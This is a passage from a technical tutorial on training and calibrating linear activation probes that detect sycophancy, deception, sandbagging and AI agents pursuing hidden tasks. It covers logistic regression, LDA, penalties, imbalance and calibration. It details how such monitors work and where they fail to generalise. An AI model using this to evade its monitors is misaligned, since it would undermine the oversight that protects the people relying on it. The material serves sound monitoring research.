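Variance was a poor guide to which components were useful. Yoo and Skapars also tried keeping the same number of components but choosing those with the most variance. On Insider Trading Confirm, the probe did as well as it had with the components found by the search, but it did much worse on the other two sets. This is because the search had mostly chosen components with less variance. In the published lists, only 3 of its 35 selections across the three sets were among the 12 components with the most variance, compared with 10 of the 15 components that the original probe weighted most heavily.

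Ranking components by how heavily a probe weights them did not solve the problem either. Using the role-playing probe's top components worked no better on new data than using the full activations. Ranking them with probes trained on the new data helped on Insider Trading Report but gave below-chance results on Sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars also tried a selection method that needs no data from the new situations. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs. The table compares a probe on these 19 components with the other probes on the two harder sets.

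| Training data and components | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing, 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing, components chosen with test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| The test set's own data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The components the language model chose closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the label-guided search on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. They also beat both the 19 components with the most variance and the 81 the model had not chosen. On Insider Trading Confirm, the original probe already did well, so the comparison is not very informative.

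The descriptions give some idea of what carries over. One component that the search chose for two test sets contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and GPT-5-mini gave it a 6. The search also chose a component for the same two sets that contrasts medical leave with project updates, and GPT-5-mini gave it a 3. That score seems reasonable from the description alone. Either the description is incomplete or the component helped for reasons unrelated to deception.

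Yoo and Skapars note that they used one model and one source of training data, and that they did not intervene on any component to test whether it does what its description suggests. They also did not test random sets of 19 components as a control, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the language model's judgement and how much from using fewer components.

The company compares 20, 50, 100 and 200 components with the full 4,096 dimensions. In cross-validation, the AUROC levels off at 100 components and is about the same without PCA. The company keeps 100, mainly so that it can try different classifiers and penalties faster. It plans to compare the finished probe with one trained without PCA on labelled real replies.

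## Fitting the direction: logistic regression and its alternatives

The company has turned its 1,000 labelled replies into 1,000 vectors of 100 components, and still has to find the weights w and the bias b. Logistic regression finds them by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the prediction error. Two older methods, the difference of means and linear discriminant analysis, calculate a direction straight from the class averages.

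### The logistic loss and its gradient

Let y be 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for an honest one, and let p be the probe's probability. The logistic loss of one reply is

loss = −log p if y = 1, and −log(1 − p) if y = 0

A sycophantic reply costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average loss plus an L2 penalty of strength λ:

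J(w, b) = (1/n) Σ loss(i) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is simply p − y, so the gradients are

gradient for w = (1/n) Σ (p(i) − y(i))·x(i) + λw

gradient for b = (1/n) Σ (p(i) − y(i))

Gradient descent starts from some w and b, usually zero, and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of these gradients. Each step adds each sycophantic reply's activation to w in proportion to 1 − p, and subtracts each honest reply's activation in proportion to p. A sycophantic reply with a probability of 0.3 therefore has 70 times the influence of one with a probability of 0.99, and the replies that the probe gets wrong or barely right affect the direction most. The penalty shrinks w by a fixed fraction at each step. The bias rises while the average probability is below the share of sycophantic replies, and settles when the two are equal.

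The loss has no false minimum where the search could get stuck. Library routines use faster methods than plain gradient descent to search for the same minimum.

### Why the weights can grow without limit

Without a penalty, there may be no minimum to find. Suppose the company skips PCA and wants each reply i to have some target score t(i). This gives it 1,000 equations,

w·x(i) + b = t(i)

with 4,097 unknowns. Unless some activations happen to be exact combinations of others, the equations have a solution for any targets at all. The company can set the targets to +1 for sycophantic replies and −1 for honest ones, and the resulting probe separates the training set perfectly. Multiplying w and b by 10 turns the scores into +10 and −10, and the average loss falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. Multiplying by 10 again lowers it further. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights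 are best.

A fitting routine still returns an answer because it stops after a set number of steps or when progress slows, so the length of w depends on the stopping rule. If gradient descent keeps running, the direction of w gradually approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest gap.

A flat surface can sometimes separate the two classes perfectly even when there are more examples than dimensions. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes an earlier result by Cover for labels assigned by coin toss. In large datasets, a flat surface can almost certainly separate such labels if the number of dimensions is more than half the number of examples, and almost certainly cannot if it is less. For 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 500 dimensions.

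Candès and Sur calculated the limit for other cases, assuming normally distributed inputs. It falls when one class is rare, to 0.255 dimensions per example if 90% of the labels belong to one class and the inputs do not predict them. It also falls as the label becomes easier to predict. Their formula gives roughly 0.2 for a balanced label that the best possible probe could predict with about 88% accuracy. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of distributions. The company's 100 components give a ratio of 0.1, so its two classes probably overlap and finite weights exist. The full activations have a ratio of 4.1.

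### Choosing the penalty strength

The L2 penalty guarantees finite weights, because doubling w eventually costs more than it saves. Take a training set of only two replies in one dimension, a sycophantic one at x = 1 and an honest one at x = −1. The bias is then zero, and setting the gradient to zero gives these weights:

| λ | Weight | Probability for the sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
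| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0 | No finite value | Approaches 1 |

All of these probes rank the two replies correctly, and the penalty changes only how close their probabilities are to 0 or 1. In many dimensions the penalty also changes the direction, because a strong penalty shrinks the large weights a probe needs to use dimensions in which the activations vary little.

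Software may ask for the penalty strength or for its inverse. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, its parameter C is the inverse, so a small C means a strong penalty. The default is C = 1, which means that a developer who sets nothing still gets a penalised probe. From version 1.10, scikit-learn replaces C with a parameter called alpha, equal to 1/C. Alpha is weighed against the sum of the losses rather than their average, so in the formula above

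λ = alpha/n = 1/(C·n)

With 1,000 replies, C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.001. If the company later trains on 10,000 replies and leaves C unchanged, λ falls to 0.0001.

Published regularisation strengths differ widely, partly because the activations have different scales. Tillman and Mossing found that C = 0.001 worked best on raw activations from GPT-4o. They also tried an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to zero, and saw no difference in performance. Bajwa and Poesio used λ = 10 on standardised activations, which is equivalent to C = 0.1 if their λ is the inverse of scikit-learn's C.

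A developer therefore has to choose the value by cross-validation. The candidates should be spaced by factors rather than equal steps, and Kantamneni and colleagues searched from C = 0.00001 to C = 100,000. The choice also depends on the measure used, because AUROC reflects only the ranking, while the average logistic loss on the held-out part also penalises confident mistakes. The company compares ten values by AUROC, finds several about equally good, and chooses the one with the strongest penalty, C = 0.01.

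### Difference of means and linear discriminant analysis

Let μ₊ be the mean activation of the sycophantic replies, μ₋ that of the honest ones, and δ = μ₊ − μ₋ the gap between them. A simple classifier assigns each new activation to the class with the nearer mean. Half the difference between the two squared distances is

½‖x − μ₋‖² − ½‖x − μ₊‖² = δ·x − ½(‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²)

The squared length of x cancels, leaving a linear probe with direction δ, called the difference-of-means probe. Its decision boundary lies halfway between the means, at right angles to the line that joins them. The probe needs no search or penalty, but it ignores how the activations vary around their means.

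Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this variation into account. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within the classes, averaged over both. LDA looks for the direction along which the class means are far apart compared with the spread within each class, so it maximises

(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of δ, and therefore

w = Σ⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The same direction results from whitening the activations with Σ, taking the difference of means and folding the whitening back into the weights.

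If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance Σ, this is also the best possible direction. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the two classes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a reply with activation x is sycophantic are

log(π₊/π₋) − ½(x − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₊) + ½(x − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₋)

Multiplying out produces the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is linear in x:

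log-odds = w·x + b

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

b = log(π₊/π₋) − ½(μ₊ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₊ − μ₋ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₋)

The probability is the sigmoid of the log-odds, which is the form logistic regression assumes. The class shares affect only the bias. If the two classes have different covariances, the squared terms do not cancel and the best surface for separating them is curved.

### When the three directions agree

The difference of means and LDA give the same direction if the activations vary equally in all directions within each class. They also agree if δ lies along a principal component of that variation. Otherwise they can differ greatly.

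Take two dimensions that each have a variance of 5 within the classes, with a covariance of 4, and suppose that sycophancy raises only the first dimension, by 2:

- The difference of means is δ = (2, 0). It uses only the first dimension and has an AUROC of 0.74 if the activations are normally distributed.
- The LDA direction is Σ⁻¹δ = (1.11, −0.89), with an AUROC of 0.85.

The second dimension contains no information about sycophancy by itself. But things that change it, such as the topic, usually change the first dimension too, so subtracting the second from the first removes noise.

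This advantage depends on the correlation staying the same. If the two dimensions keep the same variances but vary independently in real use, the AUROC falls to 0.69 for the LDA direction and stays at 0.74 for the difference of means. A direction that makes better use of the training data can therefore do worse on new data.

With large samples, logistic regression approaches the LDA direction if the activations in each class are normally distributed with equal covariance. Otherwise the two directions can differ, because LDA weights every reply equally while logistic regression depends mostly on replies near the boundary. For example, an honest reply with an activation far on the honest side of the boundary shifts μ₋ and Σ, but has almost no effect on a logistic probe that already classifies it correctly.

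With few examples, the methods become more alike. Like whitening, LDA needs a constant added to the diagonal of Σ when there are more dimensions than examples, and a large constant brings the result close to δ. In logistic regression, a very strong penalty keeps w close to zero, so every reply has nearly the same probability. The gradient is then proportional to the gap between the class means, so w also points along δ. The first step of gradient descent from zero points along δ too when the classes are balanced.

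The company can calculate the LDA direction easily because it has already applied PCA. The principal components are uncorrelated over the whole training set, so the weight for each one is the difference between the class means on that component divided by the component's variance. Using the overall covariance instead of the within-class covariance changes only the length of w.

Experiments have not shown any one method to be consistently better. The difference of means and a trained linear probe performed almost equally well in *AxBench*, and in Bajwa and Poesio's comparison the better method depended on the behaviour.

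### Class weights and resampling

If the company had trained on a random sample of real replies, the average loss would have depended almost entirely on the honest ones. A developer can restore the balance in several ways:

- Undersampling discards negatives until the classes are the same size.
- Oversampling repeats positives in the training set.
- Weighted sampling draws positives more often when the training routine picks a batch of examples.
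- Class weights multiply each example's loss, and hence its part of the gradient, by a factor that depends on its class.

The "balanced" setting in scikit-learn gives each example the weight n / (2 × the size of its class), where n is the total number of examples. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive has a weight of 88 and each negative about 0.5, so both classes have a total weight of 880. Repeating every positive 175 times would have the same effect up to a constant factor. With this weighting, the predicted probabilities apply to a population in which half the cases are positive, so they are too high for real traffic, where positives are rarer.

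Class weights make no difference to a difference-of-means probe's direction, because it averages each class separately.

### Training with one to ten positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negatives help when positives are extremely scarce. This could happen if a model misbehaves very rarely, or only when it seems unlikely to be caught. They trained 13 probes, including linear, attention and other designs with different pooling rules. The negatives were 1,750 harmless emails for spam detection on Gemma-2-9B, and 340 honest answers from the MASK benchmark for honesty on Llama-3.3-70B. They compared training on all the negatives with training on only as many negatives as positives.

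The table shows the effect of the extra negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. TPR is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The test sets were balanced, and the text messages come from a source not used in training.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | TPR, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | TPR, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
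| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The difference-of-means formula gives a rough explanation. If each dimension has variance σ² within the classes, the error in the gap between the means has variance σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². Raising the negatives to 1,750 halves it to about 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. More negatives cannot lower it below 0.2σ², because that part of the error comes from the five positives. With 100 of each, the variance is already only 0.02σ², so adding negatives helps little.

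The results for text messages are less encouraging. The extra negatives were all emails, so training on them may have fitted the probe more closely to the difference between spam and ordinary email.

Tyagi and Heimersheim used class weights for their linear probes and found they worked better than weighted sampling. In the main experiments they fixed C at 1, because someone with three positive examples cannot hold any out for validation.

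They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails, using the 1 to 10 real ones as examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and the true positive rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Raising the number to 10 or 20 times the original made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. The researchers read the synthetic emails and found that some were very similar to each other.

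Linear probes improved moderately, though the benefit tapered off at the highest multiples. But a probe that compares each activation with the two class means got much worse, probably because many similar emails shift the positive mean towards them.

In another test on spam, with Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven. Spam is a simple concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim note, so subtler misbehaviour may need more examples. If only the misbehaving model can write more examples, their quality is hard to check.

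### Other classifiers and sparse autoencoder features

A linear probe can't represent a curved surface, so a more flexible classifier might do better. Besides their logistic and PCA probes, Kantamneni and colleagues tested three such classifiers on their 113 tasks:

- k-nearest neighbours, which looks up the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
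- a neural network with one to three hidden layers

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, logistic regression still came first most often, so the extra flexibility seldom helped on datasets of this size.

Their main aim was to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained without behavioural labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or even a million. Many of these features correspond to something people can recognise, such as mentions of basketball. A probe that uses only a few relevant features might therefore need fewer examples and be less affected by noise. The researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes, then fitted logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

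A fair test has to reflect the choice a developer faces, so Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method with the best validation AUROC for each task, first from five ordinary classifiers and then with SAE probes added. With enough balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the ordinary classifiers alone.

They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on eight test sets that differed from the training data. For example, a single SAE feature recognised English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 or more, but its AUROC was only 0.64 after translation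 into French, because it hardly responds to the French phrase.

SAE features had an advantage on mislabelled data. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a quarter of the labels differed from the majority label given by three language models. On those sentences, one SAE feature matched the majority label more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. But logistic regression also revealed that the dataset contained such errors, and the two methods were about equally accurate over all sentences.

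Tillman and Mossing, by contrast, found that SAE probes on GPT-4o did better than probes on raw activations when the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens. Their raw-activation probes used either the last token or the largest value in each dimension. Kantamneni and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the disagreement. In their tests on 60 of the datasets, SAE probes with maximum pooling beat last-token probes on raw activations 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use learned attention. Part of the apparent benefit of SAEs therefore came from reading more tokens.

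### What larger probes add

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested larger probes with far more training data. Their dataset contains 163,016 conversations, half of which include a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. They trained four kinds of probe, each using the same six layers:

- The linear probe fits a separate logistic regression on each layer, reads one token and averages the six results.
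- The small neural network reads the same token in the same way, but has a hidden layer of 256 units.
- The covariance probe uses the average of the tokens in the last exchange and how their activations vary together.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that applies attention across both tokens and layers.

The first two columns of figures in the table are for the largest Qwen3.5 model, which has 397 billion parameters. The validation AUROC comes from conversations of the same kind as the training data. For the first two probes, it is the average over their six layers. The last column is for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and shows how well the probes detected AI agents pursuing a hidden task.

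| Probe | Weights | Validation AUROC | AUROC on Kimi K3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25,000 | 0.925 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| Axial | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 0.98 |

In the agent test, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each action, followed by a ready-made "Yes" or "No". The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. This method requires more computation by the language model than a probe that only reads existing activations.

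On every larger model except Kimi K3, all four probes were within 0.05 of each other in the same test. They also performed similarly on false statements about politically sensitive topics, where each had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The covariance and axial probes did consistently better than the other two when a model had changed its answer to a factual question because of a hint.

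The linear probe and the small neural network read the same token, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of size. On Kimi K3 agents, the network gained 0.05 over the linear probe. The other two probes gained a further 0.04, but they also read many more tokens and combine the layers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a more complex probe from that of more input. The covariance probe did better than the small network with about half as many weights.

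The linear probes may also have had room to improve. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and the linear probe's validation loss was still falling at the highest one. None of the selected probes used a penalty on the weights. This is not very surprising for the linear probe, because it had about 153,000 training examples for 4,097 parameters (weights and bias) on each layer.

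The amount of data probably also explains much of the difference from the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose neural networks seldom beat logistic regression. They had at most 1,024 examples per task, about 150 times fewer than Hollinsworth and colleagues, who found that detection of the hidden tasks kept improving as they added training data, up to the full set. The company has only 1,000 replies, an amount much closer to that of Kantamneni and colleagues, so a probe with millions of weights would have little to learn from.

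## Why the raw probability is often wrong

Among replies that a probe scores at 0.9, the share that are sycophantic may differ from 90%. Several ordinary training choices make the predicted probability differ from the true frequency, often without affecting the AUROC.

### Calibration and ranking

Let Y be 1 for a reply that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not. A probe is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

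P(Y = 1 | predicted probability = p) = p

The condition applies to one population of replies. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that the probabilities of a language model used as a judge can be right for one kind of task and wrong for another. The condition also concerns averages. Suppose half of the replies with a prediction of 0.75 are of a kind that is always sycophantic, and the other half are of a kind that is sycophantic 50% of the time. The prediction is calibrated, but it is wrong for both kinds.

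The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. The logistic function converts scores of 3, 1 and −2 to probabilities of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.12. Multiplying the scores by 5 preserves their order but raises the middle probability to 0.993, so at most one of the two sets of probabilities can be calibrated.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own stated confidence as predictors of whether a forecast will prove correct. The two rank forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. But when the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time, while the probe's probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies. The probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus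 Shifts* (2026) are much worse calibrated. They rank medical answers well but have an average calibration error of 0.341.

### Measuring the error

A reliability diagram shows how well a probe is calibrated. The developer sorts test replies into bins by predicted probability, then plots each bin's average prediction on the horizontal axis and its share of positive replies on the vertical axis. A calibrated probe's points lie near the diagonal. If the probe is overconfident, so that its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, the points lie below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left. An underconfident probe shows the opposite pattern. If every probability is too high, all the points lie below the diagonal.

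Two numbers can describe these patterns without bins. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, define them by fitting a second logistic regression to the test labels, with the probe's score s as its only input:

- The calibration intercept is the value of a in log-odds = a + s. A negative value means that the predictions are too high on average.
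- The calibration slope is the value of b in log-odds = a′ + b·s. A value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a value above 1 means that they are too moderate.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the reliability diagram, weighting each bin by its number of replies:

ECE = Σ (replies in bin / all replies) × |average prediction − share of positives|

Suppose 100 test replies fall into two bins. The probe gives 50 of them a probability of 0.95, and 40 of these (80%) are sycophantic. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.05, and 5 of these (10%) are sycophantic. The gaps between predicted probability and observed rate are 0.15 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the replies, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

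The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is the label. In a group of replies that all have the same prediction p and of which a share f is positive, this average splits into two parts:

average of (p − y)² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second is smallest when f is close to 0 or 1, so it measures how well the probe separates the classes. In the example, the first part is 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 and the second part is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.125, so the Brier score is 0.1375.

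Log loss is the logistic loss from training, averaged over test replies. Like the Brier score, it is lowest on average when each prediction equals the true frequency, but it penalises confident mistakes far more. If the probe gives a sycophantic reply a 0.0001 probability of being sycophantic, that reply adds 9.2 to the total log loss, whereas no reply can add more than 1 to the sum of squared errors used in the Brier score.

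The table compares three sets of predictions for the same 100 replies.

| Predictions | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 for every reply | 0.5 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.69 |

The last row shows a predictor that gives every reply the same probability, the overall share of sycophantic replies. Its ECE is perfect, but it cannot distinguish sycophantic replies from the others. Afrin and Shihab therefore rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss, and treat ECE as a secondary measure.

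### How the bins affect ECE

Wide bins can hide errors, because predictions that are too high cancel out those that are too low in the same bin. If all 100 replies in the example shared one bin, the average prediction would be 0.50 and the share of positives would be 0.45. The ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, even though the predictions were the same.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, since each contains few replies and its share of positives is noisy. ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of m replies, a perfectly calibrated probe has an average gap of about

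0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

If the company's 200 test replies were spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 replies, this would fall to about 0.02. An ECE of 0.07 on the company's test set is therefore no evidence of poor calibration, and a difference of 0.02 between two probes would be weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

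ECE can also be misleadingly low when the behaviour is rare. If the probe gives 1% of real replies a probability of 0.9 and only 30% of those are sycophantic, they add 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 to the ECE, yet they may be the only replies that anyone reviews. The Brier score can be misleadingly low for rare behaviour too. If 2% of replies are sycophantic, predicting 0.02 for every reply gives a score of 0.0196, which looks excellent beside the values in the table.

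### Too many dimensions for the data

Logistic regression fits chance patterns in the training replies along with real ones, and every extra dimension adds more chance patterns. Fitting them makes the training scores more extreme. In new replies, the chance patterns no longer match the labels, but the scores are still extreme.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, calculated how much this inflates the weights. They assumed independent, normally distributed inputs, labels that follow a logistic model exactly, and a fit without a penalty. In their main simulation, with 4,000 examples and 800 dimensions, the fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large. With ten examples per dimension instead of five, the factor was 1.17. These results contradict a common rule of thumb that five or ten examples per dimension are enough. The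 theory applies strictly to very large datasets with a fixed ratio of dimensions to examples, but it matched simulations with as few as 200 dimensions. It also correctly predicted the inflation for inputs limited to the values 0, 1 and 2, like genetic markers.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved what happens to the probabilities. With d dimensions and n examples, they assume that:

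- the inputs follow a standard normal distribution
- the labels follow a logistic model without a bias term
- the fit has no penalty
- d and n both grow without limit, while d/n approaches a fixed and sufficiently small value

Under these conditions, the fitted probe is overconfident at every predicted probability between 0.5 and 1 and, by symmetry, at every one below 0.5. When d/n is small, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, by a factor that depends on the predicted probability and on how strongly the inputs predict the label. The probe has the right form and more examples than weights, so overconfidence can arise without a wrong model or memorisation of the training set.

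Their formula shows where it comes from. Let w* be the true weights, w the fitted ones, θ the angle between them and Z a standard normal variable. Among cases with a fitted score s, the share of positives is the average over Z of

sigmoid( (‖w*‖/‖w‖)·cos θ·s + ‖w*‖·sin θ·Z )

If w is too long, the first term is smaller than s. If w also points in a slightly wrong direction, the first term shrinks further, and the second term adds variation that the probe's score does not capture. Averaging over this variation pulls the share of positives towards one half.

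Combining this formula with Sur and Candès's theory gives the figures below for 1,000 training examples, assuming the true scores have a variance of 5, as in their main example.

| Dimensions | Examples per dimension | Weights too large by a factor of | Share of positives among cases predicted at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1.07 | 86% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.17 | 81% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.50 | 69% |

The gap depends on the strength of the signal. If the true scores had a variance of 1, the share in the first row would be about 83%.

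Extra weights can also harm calibration in nonlinear probes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples per domain, small neural networks had larger calibration errors than linear probes.

### The company's probe before and after PCA

Without PCA, the company would have 4,096 dimensions for 1,000 replies, and the theorem would not apply. The two classes would be separable, so an unpenalised fit would push nearly every probability close to 0 or 1. If all the probabilities were exactly 0 or 1, the ECE would equal the error rate. With 20 missed sycophantic replies and 5 false alarms among 200 test replies, both would be 25/200 = 0.125.

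The few moderate predictions would be no more reliable than the extreme ones. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for separable data with almost no penalty, cases predicted at 75% are positive only about half the time. When the weights are very large, only cases almost exactly on the boundary between the classes receive such a moderate prediction.

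With 100 components, the company has ten examples per dimension. Cutting the components to 50 would double that to 20 and, by the theorem, roughly halve the overconfidence of an unpenalised probe. The cut would be worthwhile only if the discarded components carried little information about sycophancy.

The theorem assumes equal variances, but it extends to any centred normal distribution with variance in every direction, because unpenalised logistic regression makes the same predictions after any reversible linear rescaling. The unequal variances of the company's components are therefore not a problem. The other assumptions are harder to meet. Real components may not be normally distributed, and the log-odds of sycophancy may not be linear in the 100 components that the company kept. The company also fits a bias and uses a penalty, and the theorem assumes neither.

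The theorem therefore shows that ten or twenty examples per dimension do not guarantee calibrated probabilities, even with a perfectly chosen model. We cannot infer from it that the company's predictions of 90% should be 81%, or even that they are too high.

Some evidence suggests that the effect also occurs when the assumptions don't hold. Bai and colleagues trained logistic regression on 25,000 photographs from five classes, with 3,072 numbers per photograph, and found it overconfident on test images. Clarté and colleagues studied labels whose probabilities follow a slightly different curve from the sigmoid. In their setting, more data reduced the calibration error but did not remove it, because the probe could not match the curve exactly. The remaining error was only about 0.001 at a prediction of 75%, though a worse mismatch could leave more.

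### A penalty that is too strong

An L2 penalty counteracts the inflation, but a strong one can pull probabilities too close to 0.5. In the earlier example with two training replies, λ = 1 gave the sycophantic reply a probability of only 0.60.

Clarté and colleagues analysed this for normally distributed inputs and found that overconfidence turned into underconfidence as the penalty increased. They then compared choosing the penalty by the lowest error rate on validation data with choosing it by the lowest logistic loss. Both led to nearly the same test performance, but choosing by loss made the probe much less overconfident in most settings. With small training sets, choosing by loss could make the probe slightly underconfident, and with more examples and noisier labels, choosing by error rate sometimes gave better calibration.

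Clarté and colleagues found that better calibration on average did not always mean better individual predictions. When they chose the penalty by loss rather than by error rate, cases with the same prediction of 75% varied more in the probabilities that an ideal statistical method gave them.

The company chose the strongest penalty among those with about the same AUROC. This rule tends to produce small weights, and the AUROC does not show whether they are too small, so the probe may be underconfident. The company can't work out from theory whether the penalty or the inflation has the larger effect, so it has to check on replies it did not use for fitting.

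### Balanced training data

The odds that a reply is sycophantic are 1 to 1 in the company's balanced training set, but 1 to 49 in real use. By Bayes' rule, if the replies within each class are otherwise alike in both settings, every score is too high by

log(49) ≈ 3.89

Even a probe with perfect calibration on balanced data would then be far off in real use:

| Predicted probability | Share of sycophantic replies in real use |
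|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 0.98 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 67% |

Class weights and resampling shift the scores in the same way. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this by fitting logistic regressions that predicted malignancy to data from 3,369 women with tumours, about a fifth of them malignant. Balancing the training data left the AUROC at 0.79 to 0.80, but moved the calibration intercept from about 0.05 to between −1.32 and −1.50. The expected shift is about −1.4.

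*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets and several kinds of model. One dataset contained 4,407 patients with chest pain, of whom 11.1% had coronary artery disease. Oversampling the positive cases left a logistic regression's AUROC at 0.76 but raised its Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201. Its calibration intercept fell from 0.05 to −2.08, a shift of −2.13, which is close to the expected −log(88.9/11.1) = −2.08.

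Both groups advise against routine balancing and suggest moving the decision threshold instead. Their advice fits cases where the labels already exist. The company has to pay for its labels and would find few sycophantic replies in a random sample, so it has good reason to balance its training set. But the company can't treat the resulting probabilities as frequencies in real traffic.

### Missing ambiguous cases and mismatched pooling

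Removing ambiguous examples from the training data can make a probe overconfident on real replies. Suppose 100 real replies have similar activations and careful reviewers would call 70 of them sycophantic. A judge is confident about only 40 of these replies, 36 sycophantic and 4 honest, and the company drops the rest. A probe trained on those 40 would give such replies a probability of about 0.90, although the true share is 0.70. If the company filters its test set in the same way, the reliability diagram won't show this overconfidence.

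McKenzie and colleagues also filtered out ambiguous texts, but their probes mostly underestimated how often GPT-4o labelled texts high-stakes. The move from synthetic to real text may have outweighed any effect of the filtering, which they did not test separately. It is therefore hard to predict from one feature of a probe's training whether its probabilities will be too high or too low.

Changing the pooling rule after training also changes what a score means. In the earlier 100-token reply, where one token scores 8 and the others score −1, the mean score of −0.91 gives a probability of 0.29, and the maximum of 8 gives 0.9997. If the company fits its probe to average activations and then raises an alarm on the highest token score, the sigmoid still returns a number between 0 and 1, but training did not fit that number to how often the behaviour occurs.

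Even when the rule for combining token scores stays the same, a change in text length can make the probabilities wrong. If a probe uses the maximum and is calibrated on short replies, it will give long ones probabilities that are too high. An average over the first few tokens of a reply varies more than an average over the whole reply, so if the company checks its probe's running average while the model is still writing, the early probabilities will be more extreme than the finished replies in its training set justify.

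## Repairing the probabilities

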